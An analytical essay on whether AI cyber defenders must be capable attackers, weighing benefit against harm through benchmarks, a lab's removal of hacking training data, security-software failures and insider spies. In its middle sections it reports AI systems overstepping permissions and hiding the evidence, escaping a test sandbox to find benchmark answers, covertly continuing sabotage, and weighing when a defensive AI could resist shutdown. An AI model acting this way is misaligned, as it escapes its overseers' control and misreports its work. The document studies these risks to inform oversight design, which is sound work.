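The need for a shared understanding of the field shows only that defenders must know how attacks work. Searching for weaknesses takes more than that knowledge, but a defender can find and fix a flaw without ever exploiting it. Only the evenly matched contests require a defender to be able to fight. The nearest equivalent in computer security is an intruder and a guard active on the same network, and even there the guard mainly has to remove the intruder, not break into anything.

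None of these reasons concerns the defender's disposition, because the author assumes the defender is aligned. If the thesis is true, the argument for weaker alignment loses much of its force. People would be relying on an AI that had every capability needed to cause a catastrophe, and its alignment would be one of the few things preventing one.

### Four defensive jobs

Penetration testing, rewriting software in memory-safe languages, designing vaccines and cleaning indoor air are all protective, but some need far more of an attacker's skill than others.

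| Job | Must know how attacks work | Must be able to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | In detail | Yes |
| Memory-safe rewriting | Very little | No |
| Vaccine design | In part | No |
| Indoor air cleaning | Very little | No |

Penetration testers attack a client's systems, with permission, to find out how a real attacker would get in. This defensive job requires the ability to attack, because a tester who lacks the skill to break in has nothing useful to report. Only the client's permission separates the tester's work from a criminal's. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, writes that a skilled and well-funded team can already get into any organisation it wants, and that anyone who has ordered a penetration test will confirm this. An AI that does this job well could also break into organisations that haven't ordered a test.

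Memory-safe rewriting is one of the broad countermeasures in the author's objection. Many serious flaws come from programs that read or write outside the memory set aside for them. Rewriting such a program in a language like Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could make these errors, removes the flaws without anyone having to find them. The AI has to understand what the old program does, but not how to exploit it.

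Even so, an AI that rewrites software can do serious harm without any skill at attacking. It could write a login check that also accepts a secret password, and the compiler would accept the code because it handles memory correctly. Adding a backdoor while writing a system is easier than breaking into a well-defended one. The lack of offensive skill therefore lowers H much less for an AI that writes code than for one that only reads it, unless people check the code well.

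An AI that designs vaccines has to know which parts of a virus the immune system can recognise, and preferably how the virus might change to escape recognition. Some of that knowledge would also help an attacker, but the AI doesn't need to be able to make, grow or spread a dangerous virus. Unlike work on measles or seasonal flu vaccines, designing vaccines against diseases that don't exist yet requires the AI to predict what an attacker might create, which moves the job closer to offence.

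Indoor air cleaning is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a defender must be able to attack. Filters trap particles whatever germs they carry, so they work against diseases nobody has identified. The engineer, human or AI, needs to understand airflow, fans and the size of the particles people breathe out. But filters don't stop diseases that spread through food or touch, so a supporter of the claim can fairly reply that some other part of the defence would still have to deal with everything the filters miss.

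The table lists what each job requires, but a general model that can do the job may be able to do much more. People can have the defensive skill without the offensive one only if developers can separate the two.

### Separating the skills

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Mythos Preview model divides cyber work into three categories by how likely it is to be harmless. Finding vulnerabilities is "dual use", because it is often benign. Developing exploits is "high risk dual use", because it has some benign uses but could cause significant harm. Creating self-spreading computer worms is prohibited, because almost nobody has a good reason to do it. Most defensive work on software requires dual-use skills, and penetration testing also requires the high-risk skills.

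Two of Anthropic's tests measure finding and exploiting software weaknesses separately. In CyberGym, a model gets a general description of a known weakness in real open-source software and must reproduce it. Across 1,507 tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 83%, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 65%.

In the exploitation test, the models had to attack an old version of the Firefox browser with some of its protections left out. Anthropic gave each model 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered as starting points, with five attempts at each, and asked it to copy a secret file. In Anthropic's earlier work with Mozilla, Opus 4.6 had turned such flaws into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did much better than both older models. It could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

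Opus 4.6 was therefore useful for finding flaws but could barely attack. In CyberBinGym, too, the best agent found the flaw far more often than it exploited it. An AI can thus be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them, at least for a while. But Mythos Preview, the next major step in capability, was much better at both, with a far larger gain in exploitation. Nobody had designed Opus 4.6's weakness at attacking as a safety feature, and it seems to have been a stage in development.

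A model may be able to judge which flaws an attacker could use without being able to exploit them itself. Sonnet 4.6 did better when Anthropic removed the two most exploitable flaws from the test. After reading a few of its logs, the company's researchers suspected that Sonnet had correctly picked those two as the best candidates but failed to exploit them. With the two gone, it explored more widely. Maintainers who have more reported flaws than they can patch need this kind of judgement to know which ones are dangerous. But the researchers' explanation is a guess from a few logs, and a model's judgement is harder to trust if it can't demonstrate the exploit.

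None of the card's cyber benchmarks measures how well a model patches software. This is a gap in the evidence, because a model that could find and fix flaws but not exploit them would be the ideal defender for anyone worried about its alignment.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, tried to remove offensive skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws had risen steadily as the company expanded the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks, so it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

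Moonshot then ran its own exploitation test on the released model and on a version trained without the removal. For each task, the model received a program's source code, its compiled form and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing, with the usual protections on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

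The removal roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unrestricted version had improved on K3 by 57.2 points, and the removal erased only 9.5 of them, about a sixth of the improvement. Much of what makes a model good at attacking software seems to be general skill at programming and at persisting with long tasks, which fits the symmetry thesis.

Developers might be able to remove more attacking ability than this experiment did. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and Moonshot took the security material out of the later stages only, so the model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its first and largest stage of training. A filter will also miss some material. A lab that excluded such material from the start might get a much weaker attacker, but perhaps also a worse programmer.

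The removal's effect on defensive skill is unknown. Maier's account of the announcement doesn't compare the two versions at finding or patching flaws. The removal would have been a clear gain if the model had lost 9.5 points of attacking skill and no defensive skill, but if it had also lost 20 points at finding flaws, Moonshot would have weakened defenders more than attackers. Moonshot has a reason to measure this, because it argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

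K3 was strong on general benchmarks but well behind leading American models at exploits. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, as a White House adviser has alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attack code, so those outputs would have taught K3 to program but not to attack. If so, a developer could produce a capable general model with little offensive skill by controlling what it learns from. This explanation is a conjecture, and the gap did not last. K3's successor solved 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks even after the removal.

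K3's limited skill did not make it safe either. Constantin reports that in August it escaped from a sealed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers on the internet. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, tested K3 with UK AISI and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. A model that is bad at attacking but still attempts it can do harm where protections are weak.

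The leading models are now capable attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that, with their cyber safeguards disabled, the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. A firm might also want to use these general models for its defence.

A firm could still choose a weaker model to defend its network, so that the model could do less harm if it acted against the firm. Saxe's argument against restricting capable models suggests that the firm would lose an advantage by doing so. Defenders outnumber attackers, control the software under attack, and can use the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. Attackers can use open-weight models that are only a few months behind the best, and can strip out their safety training, so the firm's choice would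 not reduce their offensive skill.

Saxe's argument is about people who misuse AI, and it is convincing where the main danger comes from outside. It applies less to an AI that might itself misbehave, because a stronger model may be both a better guard against hackers and a greater risk inside the firm. In the formula, greater skill raises both B and H. For an AI that only reads code in a sealed environment and reports flaws, skill raises B much more than H, so the firm should use the best model it can get. If the AI can act across the whole network, H may rise faster than B.

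### What keeps a capable defender to its job

If the best defenders are able to attack, their disposition and the restrictions people place on them are what keep them to defensive work. Either could fail, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had revealed that its own models were involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a defender whose skill and alignment both improved. In April, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model the company had released, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it could measure. In the same passage, Anthropic said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

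Anthropic compares AI models to mountain guides to explain how a more careful model can also be more dangerous. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and follow that guide to more remote and dangerous places. The company names three effects for AI. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts badly. It often works in ways that are less intuitive to an ordinary user, which makes casual oversight harder. And because it usually performs well, people give it more freedom and watch it less.

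The first of these effects raises H, and the other two lower c, the share of misbehaviour that people catch. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 1% of jobs, its overseers catch 90% of the cases in time, and the harm is otherwise 100. The expected harm per job is

0.01 × (1 − 0.9) × 100 = 0.1

Now suppose its successor misbehaves in only 0.2% of jobs, but its overseers catch only half of the cases and the harm is 1,000. The expected harm is

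0.002 × (1 − 0.5) × 1,000 = 1

A record score on an alignment test doesn't settle whether an AI is safe enough for a job. Suppose a new model behaves five times better than the last one but could do ten times as much harm. Its alignment has to improve enough to match both its greater skill and the trust people place in it because of that skill.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, call the climbing analogy faulty. A climber chooses the mountain and trusts a person, whereas they see most people as more like passengers on an aircraft with the AI as the engine. The objection doesn't change the arithmetic, but it matters for who gets to decide that the risk is worth taking. Patients whose hospital uses a capable AI to guard its records never agreed to that risk.

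The misbehaviour Anthropic found was mostly not hostile. In rare cases the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task for a user, and some earlier versions seemed to hide what they had done. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version that inserted code into a file to give itself permission to edit something it was not supposed to touch, then removed the evidence and passed this off as tidying up. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity suggested it was trying to avoid detection. The company is fairly confident that such behaviour came from trying to complete the task and not from a hidden goal.

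That is reassuring about long-term plots, but less so about AI defenders. Working around a permission is a small act of hacking, and a defender's tasks give it many reasons to do so. An AI ordered to stop an intruder, but without access to the machine the intruder is using, has both a legitimate goal and the skill to break in. It could do so without having any goal its overseers don't share. As Anthropic notes in its risk report, the skill that helps Mythos Preview find holes in other people's systems also helps it find holes in its own restrictions.

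It is hard to say how often the final version would do this, because all the severe incidents that Anthropic observed involved earlier versions. However, Verma and Tkeshelashvili point out that the company ran a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. They also cite a UK AISI experiment in which researchers placed the model partway through an act of sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage about twice as often as earlier models, usually covertly. UK AISI did not see the model begin sabotage on its own, but a defensive AI that takes over a half-finished job from another agent could still inherit sabotage already under way.

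In its risk report, Anthropic rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview's misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The report considers several ways the model could contribute to a disaster, including undermining safety research, hiding weaknesses in code to help later misaligned models, and escaping the company's control. Anthropic uses the model internally for security, research, training and deployment safeguards. The model cannot manage access controls, but it has the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions in the report, and the company acknowledges that limited access alone does not rule out any of them. Anthropic's confidence that the risk is very low therefore depends on the model's alignment and on the systems that monitor it.

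The conclusion does not extend to Project Glasswing's partners. Anthropic left external use out of the analysis, reasoning that the risk was lower because it had not released the model generally. Restricting access does leave fewer chances for something to go wrong, but Anthropic chose the partners because they maintain important software, so one hidden weakness in their code could do much more harm than one in an ordinary customer's. Fifty partners whose products reach millions of people may give a misaligned model as much opportunity as thousands of small firms would.

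The partners' version also has fewer restrictions on attacking. Anthropic monitors the partners' use for all three categories of cyber work but does not block requests that trigger its detectors, so that defenders can use the model fully. For general releases of strong cyber models, it plans to block the prohibited category and, in many or most cases, exploit development. Without those blocks, catching the model's own misbehaviour depends partly on whether the partners check its actions closely enough to notice when it goes beyond its instructions.

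## Failures of security software with privileged access

Overseers can make a skilled AI less dangerous by giving it little access, but some defensive work is impossible without extensive access. Ordinary security software has the same problem. It often has more power over a computer than the programs it protects, and an error or a break-in at the vendor can use that power to harm customers. None of the products described here has goals that could be misaligned, so their failures give a rough idea of how much harm privileged access alone makes possible.

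### Why protective software gets so much access

Privileged access is permission to read, change or stop systems beyond what an ordinary user or program has. A security product needs to monitor nearly everything, because an intruder will look for the places it can't monitor. It also has to act faster than a person could, since a malicious program may do its damage within a second of starting. And it has to resist being switched off, because disabling it is an obvious first move for an intruder. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET says in the trade publication Channel Dive that ransomware gangs already use tools built to disable such products.

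On a Windows computer, the surest way to get all of this is to run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the rest of the machine. Ordinary programs run outside it, in user mode. If one of them fails, Windows can close it and keep running, but a failure in the kernel can crash the whole computer. Security companies accept this risk because Windows can notify their kernel code about a new program in time to stop it from doing anything. Software in user mode has traditionally learned of a new program only after it started, and malware running at the same level is as likely to disable the security software as to be stopped by it.

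Automatic updates and central management consoles also extend this power to many machines at once. A vendor can send new detection rules to all its customers as soon as attackers change their methods, often without anyone at the customer approving them. A console lets a few administrators watch and control thousands of machines. Anyone who takes over the vendor's update system or the customer's console gains the same reach.

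### The CrowdStrike outage

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, its product for detecting and blocking intrusions on Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update was routine and was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. It contained new detection rules but no new program code.

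CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the underlying mistake to February, when the company added a type of rule for spotting attackers who abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The rule type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code that ran the rules supplied only 20. Every early rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never tried to read it. Release tests, a stress test and several live deployments did not reveal the mismatch.

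One of the July rules required a particular value in the 21st input. CrowdStrike's checking program also assumed there would be 21 inputs, so it approved the rule. On customers' machines there was no 21st input, and when Falcon looked for one, it read a part of the computer's memory that it shouldn't have. In user mode this would probably have crashed only Falcon, but the code was running in the kernel, so Windows crashed too. Falcon's kernel code also loads early in start-up, to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

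Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were broad because large organisations that run critical services use Falcon. Airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services all lost machines, and Channel Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the fix, which was to start each machine in Windows' restricted "safe mode" and delete the faulty file. This was easy on a single machine, but machines that couldn't start normally couldn't receive repairs in the usual way, so staff often had to go from computer to computer. Ten days after the outage, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

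The bounded-downside argument assumes that a failed defender leaves people where they would have been without it, but on 19 July firms without Falcon were better off than firms with it. The outage also exposed a gap in Microsoft's certification programme, which had tested Falcon's kernel code only with the rule files current at the time. Later rule files also directed what Falcon did, but they counted as data, so CrowdStrike could release them without recertifying the product.

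### The SolarWinds compromise

The outage was accidental and widely known within hours, but the compromise of SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software, was deliberate and went unnoticed for more than a year. US government agencies used its Orion software to monitor their networks and manage the devices on them, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress.

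Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds' network in 2019. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) reports that they first inserted harmless test code into the company's Orion software. From February 2020 they added a hidden backdoor to a file that later went out in Orion's updates. SolarWinds unknowingly sent these updates to nearly 18,000 customers, and the backdoor gave the hackers remote access to the customers' networks. The security company FireEye detected an intruder in its own systems in November 2020 and traced it back to Orion.

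Customers who installed updates promptly, as security experts advise, let the hackers in. Most suffered nothing further, because the hackers concentrated on a few valuable targets. Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, reported that the hackers had complete access to the files and email of at least nine agencies and about 100 companies. That is about one in 165 of the customers who received the backdoor. If investigators had checked 100 random recipients for stolen files, they would have had a 54% chance of choosing none of the victims. Orion also kept managing networks correctly, so a test of whether it did its job would have found nothing wrong.

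### Cases from 2026

The most recent example is a flaw in Microsoft's Entra Connect Health, a service for monitoring the systems that handle an organisation's logins. In November, Microsoft warned customers that someone had exploited the flaw to collect administrators' email addresses and details of how customers had set up their systems. Cimpanu (2026) adds in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* that a July update introduced the flaw and Microsoft fixed it in November. The stolen data was less sensitive than the files taken through Orion, but it would help anyone planning a further attack.

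In June, Okemwa (2026) reported in *A critical exploit bypasses Microsoft Defender in Windows 11 and Windows 10* that a flaw in Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, could give attackers full control of a PC. By September, a researcher had announced a way around Microsoft's latest fix. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Falls Into a Patch-and-Bypass Cycle*, describes this as one more step in a chain of patches and bypasses.

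Defender includes kernel code that removes malware too deeply embedded to delete while Windows is running. Researchers at Check Point, another security company, found that someone with administrator rights could use this code, working as designed, to delete other files, including parts of Defender. SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender’s own driver* (2026) reports that nobody has seen this in a real attack, and that Microsoft saw no need for an urgent fix because the attacker must already be an administrator. But it is hard to see how Microsoft could remove the danger entirely, because code that can delete any malicious file can delete any file unless something else reliably decides which files are malicious.

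### What an AI adds

AI already does this kind of work. On 17 November Microsoft released Perception, a security system made of AI agents, to all customers. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) lists separate agents for simulating attacks, detecting them, and repairing the damage.

An AI differs from conventional security software partly because it can exercise judgement. Falcon could only apply its rules, even as it crashed millions of machines. A well-aligned AI might have noticed the problem after a few crashes and stopped. A disloyal one could use the same judgement to decide whom to attack and when, and to hide what it had done. The hackers who used Orion needed months inside SolarWinds before they could place their backdoor, while an AI that runs a customer's console already has the access they wanted.

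A defensive AI also needs judgement about when to resist being switched off. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's password will try to shut it down, so it should refuse some shutdown orders that look genuine. But overseers need to be able to stop an AI that is misbehaving, and that AI could also claim that the order came from an intruder. The safest arrangement is probably a switch that works from outside the network and that the AI cannot block. Intruders would then try to steal the switch's keys, but people already know how to manage that risk, for instance by requiring two people to use the switch.

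Speed makes an AI useful against intruders, but it also leaves people less time to correct its mistakes. Suppose an AI mistakes normal traffic for an attack and starts disconnecting 50 machines a second. If a person takes five minutes to notice and stop it, it will have disconnected 15,000 machines.

When many customers share one model, harmful actions can cluster just as missed attacks do. The Falcon fault was on customers' machines for months before a new rule triggered it, but CrowdStrike controlled when that rule arrived. For an AI, the trigger could be anything it reads, such as an unfamiliar but legitimate new version of a payroll program. If thousands of firms received that version on the same morning, every copy of the AI might classify it as malware and block it. Even a careful, year-long rollout of the AI might not have revealed the problem.

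### Whether the protection is worth the risk

These products probably prevent more harm than they cause. Cimpanu reports that the Bulgarian government had just removed spies who had been in its networks for at least five years and had stolen tens of millions of documents. Officials said the spies went unnoticed because the networks were fragmented and had no single monitoring platform, the kind of product that let the hackers into American agencies.

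A rough calculation also supports using the products. Losses of $5 billion over 8.5 million machines come to about $590 each. One such outage a decade would cost about $59 a year per machine, or $59,000 a year for a firm with 1,000 of them. If a serious breach would cost that firm $10 million, Falcon would make up for the outages by preventing one every 170 years. The $5 billion covers only the largest American companies, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, preventing one breach every 17 years would be enough.

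That is a good reason to buy security software, but it doesn't settle whether to give an AI the same access. For an AI, the benefit B is only the gain over a conventional product run by people. Suppose that combination prevents 100 units of harm a year, and an AI acting on its own would prevent 110. Then B is 10, not 110. If a disloyal AI with that access could do 10,000 units of harm, the tolerable failure rate is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. The Falcon calculation also covers only accidents that people can repair in a couple of weeks, whereas a disloyal AI could do lasting damage.

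### Limits on access

Since H depends on access, engineers can lower it without making the AI better aligned. CrowdStrike now releases new rules to small groups of machines first and lets customers choose when to receive them. If it had sent the July update to one machine in a thousand and waited an hour, about 8,500 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

When a fault is immediately obvious, staging therefore cuts H by a factor of 1,000 and raises the tolerable failure rate by the same factor. It would have done nothing against the SolarWinds backdoor, which nobody noticed for about nine months, or against an AI that behaved well until it had reached every customer. Staging also leaves the last customers to receive an update unprotected for longer, and AI can now turn a patch into an exploit within an hour.

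Another way to limit damage is to move security products out of the kernel. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private test of this, and the feature became generally available on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, Windows itself now does the monitoring in the kernel and notifies security products in user mode, which can tell Windows to block a program or a file change. Eight companies, including CrowdStrike and Microsoft, are preparing products that use it.

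Before the release, the Windows expert Pavel Yosifovich told Channel Dive that leaving the kernel completely was almost impossible without major redesign or weaker products. CrowdStrike's technology chief, Alex Ionescu, describes the new system as a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, so Falcon will presumably keep some code there. A full move to user mode would make crashes much less serious, but an AI there that can block any program could still block the one a hospital uses for patient records. The move also would not limit management consoles, which are powerful because they control many machines.

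Official guidance puts more weight on permissions. In May CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, written with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and four other agencies. One of its examples is an AI agent that installs patches and has permission to change files anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, which would record an intrusion. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, although installing patches didn't require access to the logs.

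The guidance recommends giving separate agents the roles of reading, planning and acting, and preventing all of them from changing logs or their own permissions. But two agents built on the same model may share the same disloyalty, so the one that acts might do whatever the one that reads suggests. A simple conventional program would be safer in the acting role. It could accept a few kinds of request, such as disconnecting one machine for an hour, and refuse everything else. It could also limit disconnections to, say, ten machines a minute, so that the AI that mistook normal traffic for an attack would disconnect 50 machines in five minutes instead of 15,000. However, the same limit would make the system useless against ransomware that spreads to 100 machines a minute.

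These restrictions also have to withstand an AI that is good at finding holes in them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by NIST, the US standards agency, with CISA and the National Security Agency, advises developers to expect advanced agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. It recommends giving agents only the access their task requires, routing their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and building ways to shut them down quickly. The document is mainly about training and testing, but its advice applies even more strongly to an agent whose job is to find vulnerabilities.

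Reversible actions are safer than permanent ones. The six agencies want a person to approve system resets and the deletion of critical records, and want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. Microsoft offers a feature that returns a Windows machine to an earlier state within minutes. This would help after an AI makes a bad change, as long as the AI can't also delete the saved states. But nobody can take back stolen data, and reconnecting a computer after an hour may not undo the harm to a patient whose treatment depended on it.

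The six agencies go further, advising organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, that rules out using AI to respond to intrusions at a power company. The strongest argument against such a strict rule is the speed of the attackers. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that attackers are using AI agents to make intrusions faster and more numerous, and that CISA has responded to many such incidents in American government bodies and critical infrastructure.

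Yet CISA also observes that these attackers use the same techniques and vulnerabilities as before. Its first recommendations are to take systems off the public internet, install patches promptly, use phishing-resistant logins, and limit permissions. None of these requires an AI with broad access to the network, and each reduces the number of attacks that only a very fast defender could stop. But prompt patching is getting harder. Microsoft fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its November updates, compared with fewer than 100 in March, and a firm that can't keep up may want an AI to install the patches.

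### Which jobs need the access

The table gives the least access with which someone could do each job properly.

| Defensive job | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| Blocking malware before it runs | Power to stop programs on every protected machine |
| Containing an intruder within seconds | Power to disconnect machines and suspend accounts |
| Installing patches across a network | Power to change software on every machine |
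| Detecting intrusions | Permission to read activity across the network |
| Watching another AI for misconduct | Permission to read what it does |
| Finding flaws and writing patches | A copy of the code |
| Verifying public software | Public code |
| Designing vaccines or air filters | Research data |

Blocking malware, containing an intruder and installing patches all require the power to change or stop other people's systems. Detecting intrusions and watching another AI require privileged access too, but only to read. An AI with read-only access can't crash anything, but it may see passwords and medical records, so its H depends largely on whether it can send them anywhere. If it can only pass alerts to the firm's own staff, it has little chance to leak this data. People or conventional software can then act on the alerts, though that takes longer. An AI can do the remaining jobs in a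 sealed environment without privileged access. Some of what it produces, such as patches, will later run with high privileges on other people's machines, so someone has to check it first.

Even in jobs that need the power to act, an AI can contribute without holding that power. It could write detection rules that people test before a conventional product applies them. The AI then could not improvise during an attack, and that ability may be the main reason for using one. People would also have to try each rule on real machines before sending it to everyone, because the Falcon outage began with a detection rule that had passed its checks.

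## Security staff as insiders

People have long done the kinds of jobs planners now want to give to AI. An insider is a person, program or AI that can do harm through legitimate access. Security staff are insiders with unusually good access because they have to see what they protect. If protective work needed little trust, a disloyal guard should be able to do only modest damage.

### Three spies in counterintelligence

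Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. Robert Hanssen did this work at the FBI, Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Kim Philby at MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, all while secretly working for Moscow. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the Justice Department's inspector general, examines the Hanssen case. *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, examines the Ames case. Hale's *Espionage, Double-Dealing and Mystery* (2020) recounts Philby's career.

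| Spy | Protective post | Access | Period | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen | Soviet counterintelligence at the FBI, from 1979 | The FBI's Soviet sources and its spy investigations | 1979–2001, on and off | Betrayed dozens of sources, at least three of whom the Soviets executed |
| Ames | Head of the CIA's Soviet counterintelligence branch, from 1983 | Every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers | 1985–1994 | Betrayed over 100 cases, and the CIA's Soviet operations virtually collapsed |
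| Philby | Head of MI6's anti-Soviet section, later its chief in Turkey and Washington | British plans against the Soviet Union, then American secrets too | At MI6 1940–1951 | Betrayed a would-be defector and guerrillas sent into Albania |

The argument that a failed defender does limited harm fits a guard who merely misses things. Hanssen was also that sort of guard. In one post he spent hours in his office listening to language tapes, and in a later one nobody checked whether he came to work. But the executions resulted from the names he handed over, which he could learn because he worked in counterintelligence.

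Hanssen's job also let him check whether anyone was after him. From 1995 he had access to the FBI's case system and ran thousands of improper searches on it, including for his own name, his address and the places where he left documents for the Russians. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after an allegation. In 1999 he came across the FBI's hunt for a spy for Russia, who was Hanssen himself. The investigators suspected a CIA officer, whose name Hanssen found within a day. He went back to spying that year, partly for money and partly to warn the Russians and so save the innocent man.

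According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the FBI was reluctant to consider itself as the source of the leak and never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during that search. Hanssen therefore did not need to steer the bureau towards the wrong suspect. Colleagues also mistook his misconduct for diligence. He once broke into their computers, grew nervous, and reported the break-in himself as proof of a security flaw, and nobody questioned it.

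Ames's post gave him cover for meeting a Soviet diplomat and a motive for betraying sources. His superiors had approved the meetings so that he could assess the diplomat as a possible source. The FBI later identified more than 14 meetings in about 14 months. It had asked the CIA at the time for his missing reports on them, but neither agency pressed the matter. In June 1985 Ames gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten important sources. He later admitted he did this partly to remove the Soviet officers best placed to tell the CIA about him. That summer he was also one of three officers who questioned Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who had defected, and he told the Soviets everything Yurchenko said.

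Ames's job also helped him with the polygraph. In 1986 he reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He explained that his work involved making such approaches to Soviets, and that he worried about receiving one in Rome, his next posting. The examiner accepted this and passed him. When the FBI reread the charts in 1993, it found that nobody had resolved the reaction. Ames passed again in 1991, on the second attempt, which made investigators less suspicious of him. They put their inquiry on hold that autumn.

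Kim Philby, a Soviet agent inside MI6, was once given a report that almost certainly described him. In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Istanbul, offered to defect and to name 314 Soviet agents in Turkey and 250 in Britain, one of whom headed a section of British counter-espionage in London. MI6's chief passed the report to Philby, who volunteered to go to Istanbul and deal with it. Soviet agents drugged Volkov and his wife, flew them to Moscow and killed them.

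In his report on what had gone wrong, Philby then suggested that Volkov had changed his mind. He left out the theory that someone had tipped off the Russians because, he later wrote, there was no solid evidence for it. His chief believed him. Dunton's *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* describes files from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, in which Philby admitted in 1963 that he had passed on the information about Volkov.

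### Ransomware negotiators

A recent case shows a similar betrayal in commercial security. Ransomware gangs lock a firm's files and demand payment to unlock them, and some victims hire a negotiator to bring the price down. Angelo Martino did this work for an American incident-response company. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* (2026), a gang called BlackCat paid Martino from April 2023 for confidential information about five of the company's clients, including the limits of their insurance policies. A gang that knows an insurer will pay up to $5 million has little reason to settle for $2 million.

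Martino also joined two other responders, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, in using BlackCat's software against further victims, one of whom paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin. The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences* (2026) reports that Goldberg worked for the security firm Sygnia and Martin was a negotiator at DigitalMint. Both pleaded guilty in December 2025 and were sentenced to four years in May 2026. Martino was sentenced to 70 months in July. *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced* (Holt, 2026) reports that officials put the victims' losses at over $75 million.

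Many criminals deploy ransomware without a job in security, so the leaks are the better test of the claim. Martino needed only to know what the clients would pay, not to control their computers, so even someone who only reads and advises can do a lot of harm if they can talk to the other side. The clients could not easily have caught this from the result, because they knew what they paid but not what an honest negotiator would have got for them.

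Clients may also be unable to tell how a problem was solved. In October 2026 the Justice Department charged the owner of a Florida ransomware-recovery firm with fraud. The charges, which are unproven, allege that the owner falsely claimed to be able to unlock files without paying the criminals (*Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged*, 2026).

### How often guards betray

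Most guards are loyal, and these cases became famous because the damage was so great, so they are poor evidence about p, the chance that any one guard will betray the job. They are better evidence about H, the harm if one does, because they show what a disloyal person can do with this kind of access.

The FBI's record allows a rough estimate of p. The bureau had about 11,000 special agents in 2003, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, whose review of the Hanssen case names two agents who spied, Hanssen and Earl Pitts. That is one in 5,500, or about 0.018%. The true rate could be lower, since far more than 11,000 people served as agents during Hanssen's 25 years at the bureau. It could also be higher, because there were other spies and some may never have been caught, as Hanssen had not been until late 2000. The figure also combines agents who chased bank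 robbers with agents who knew the names of Soviet sources and had much more to sell.

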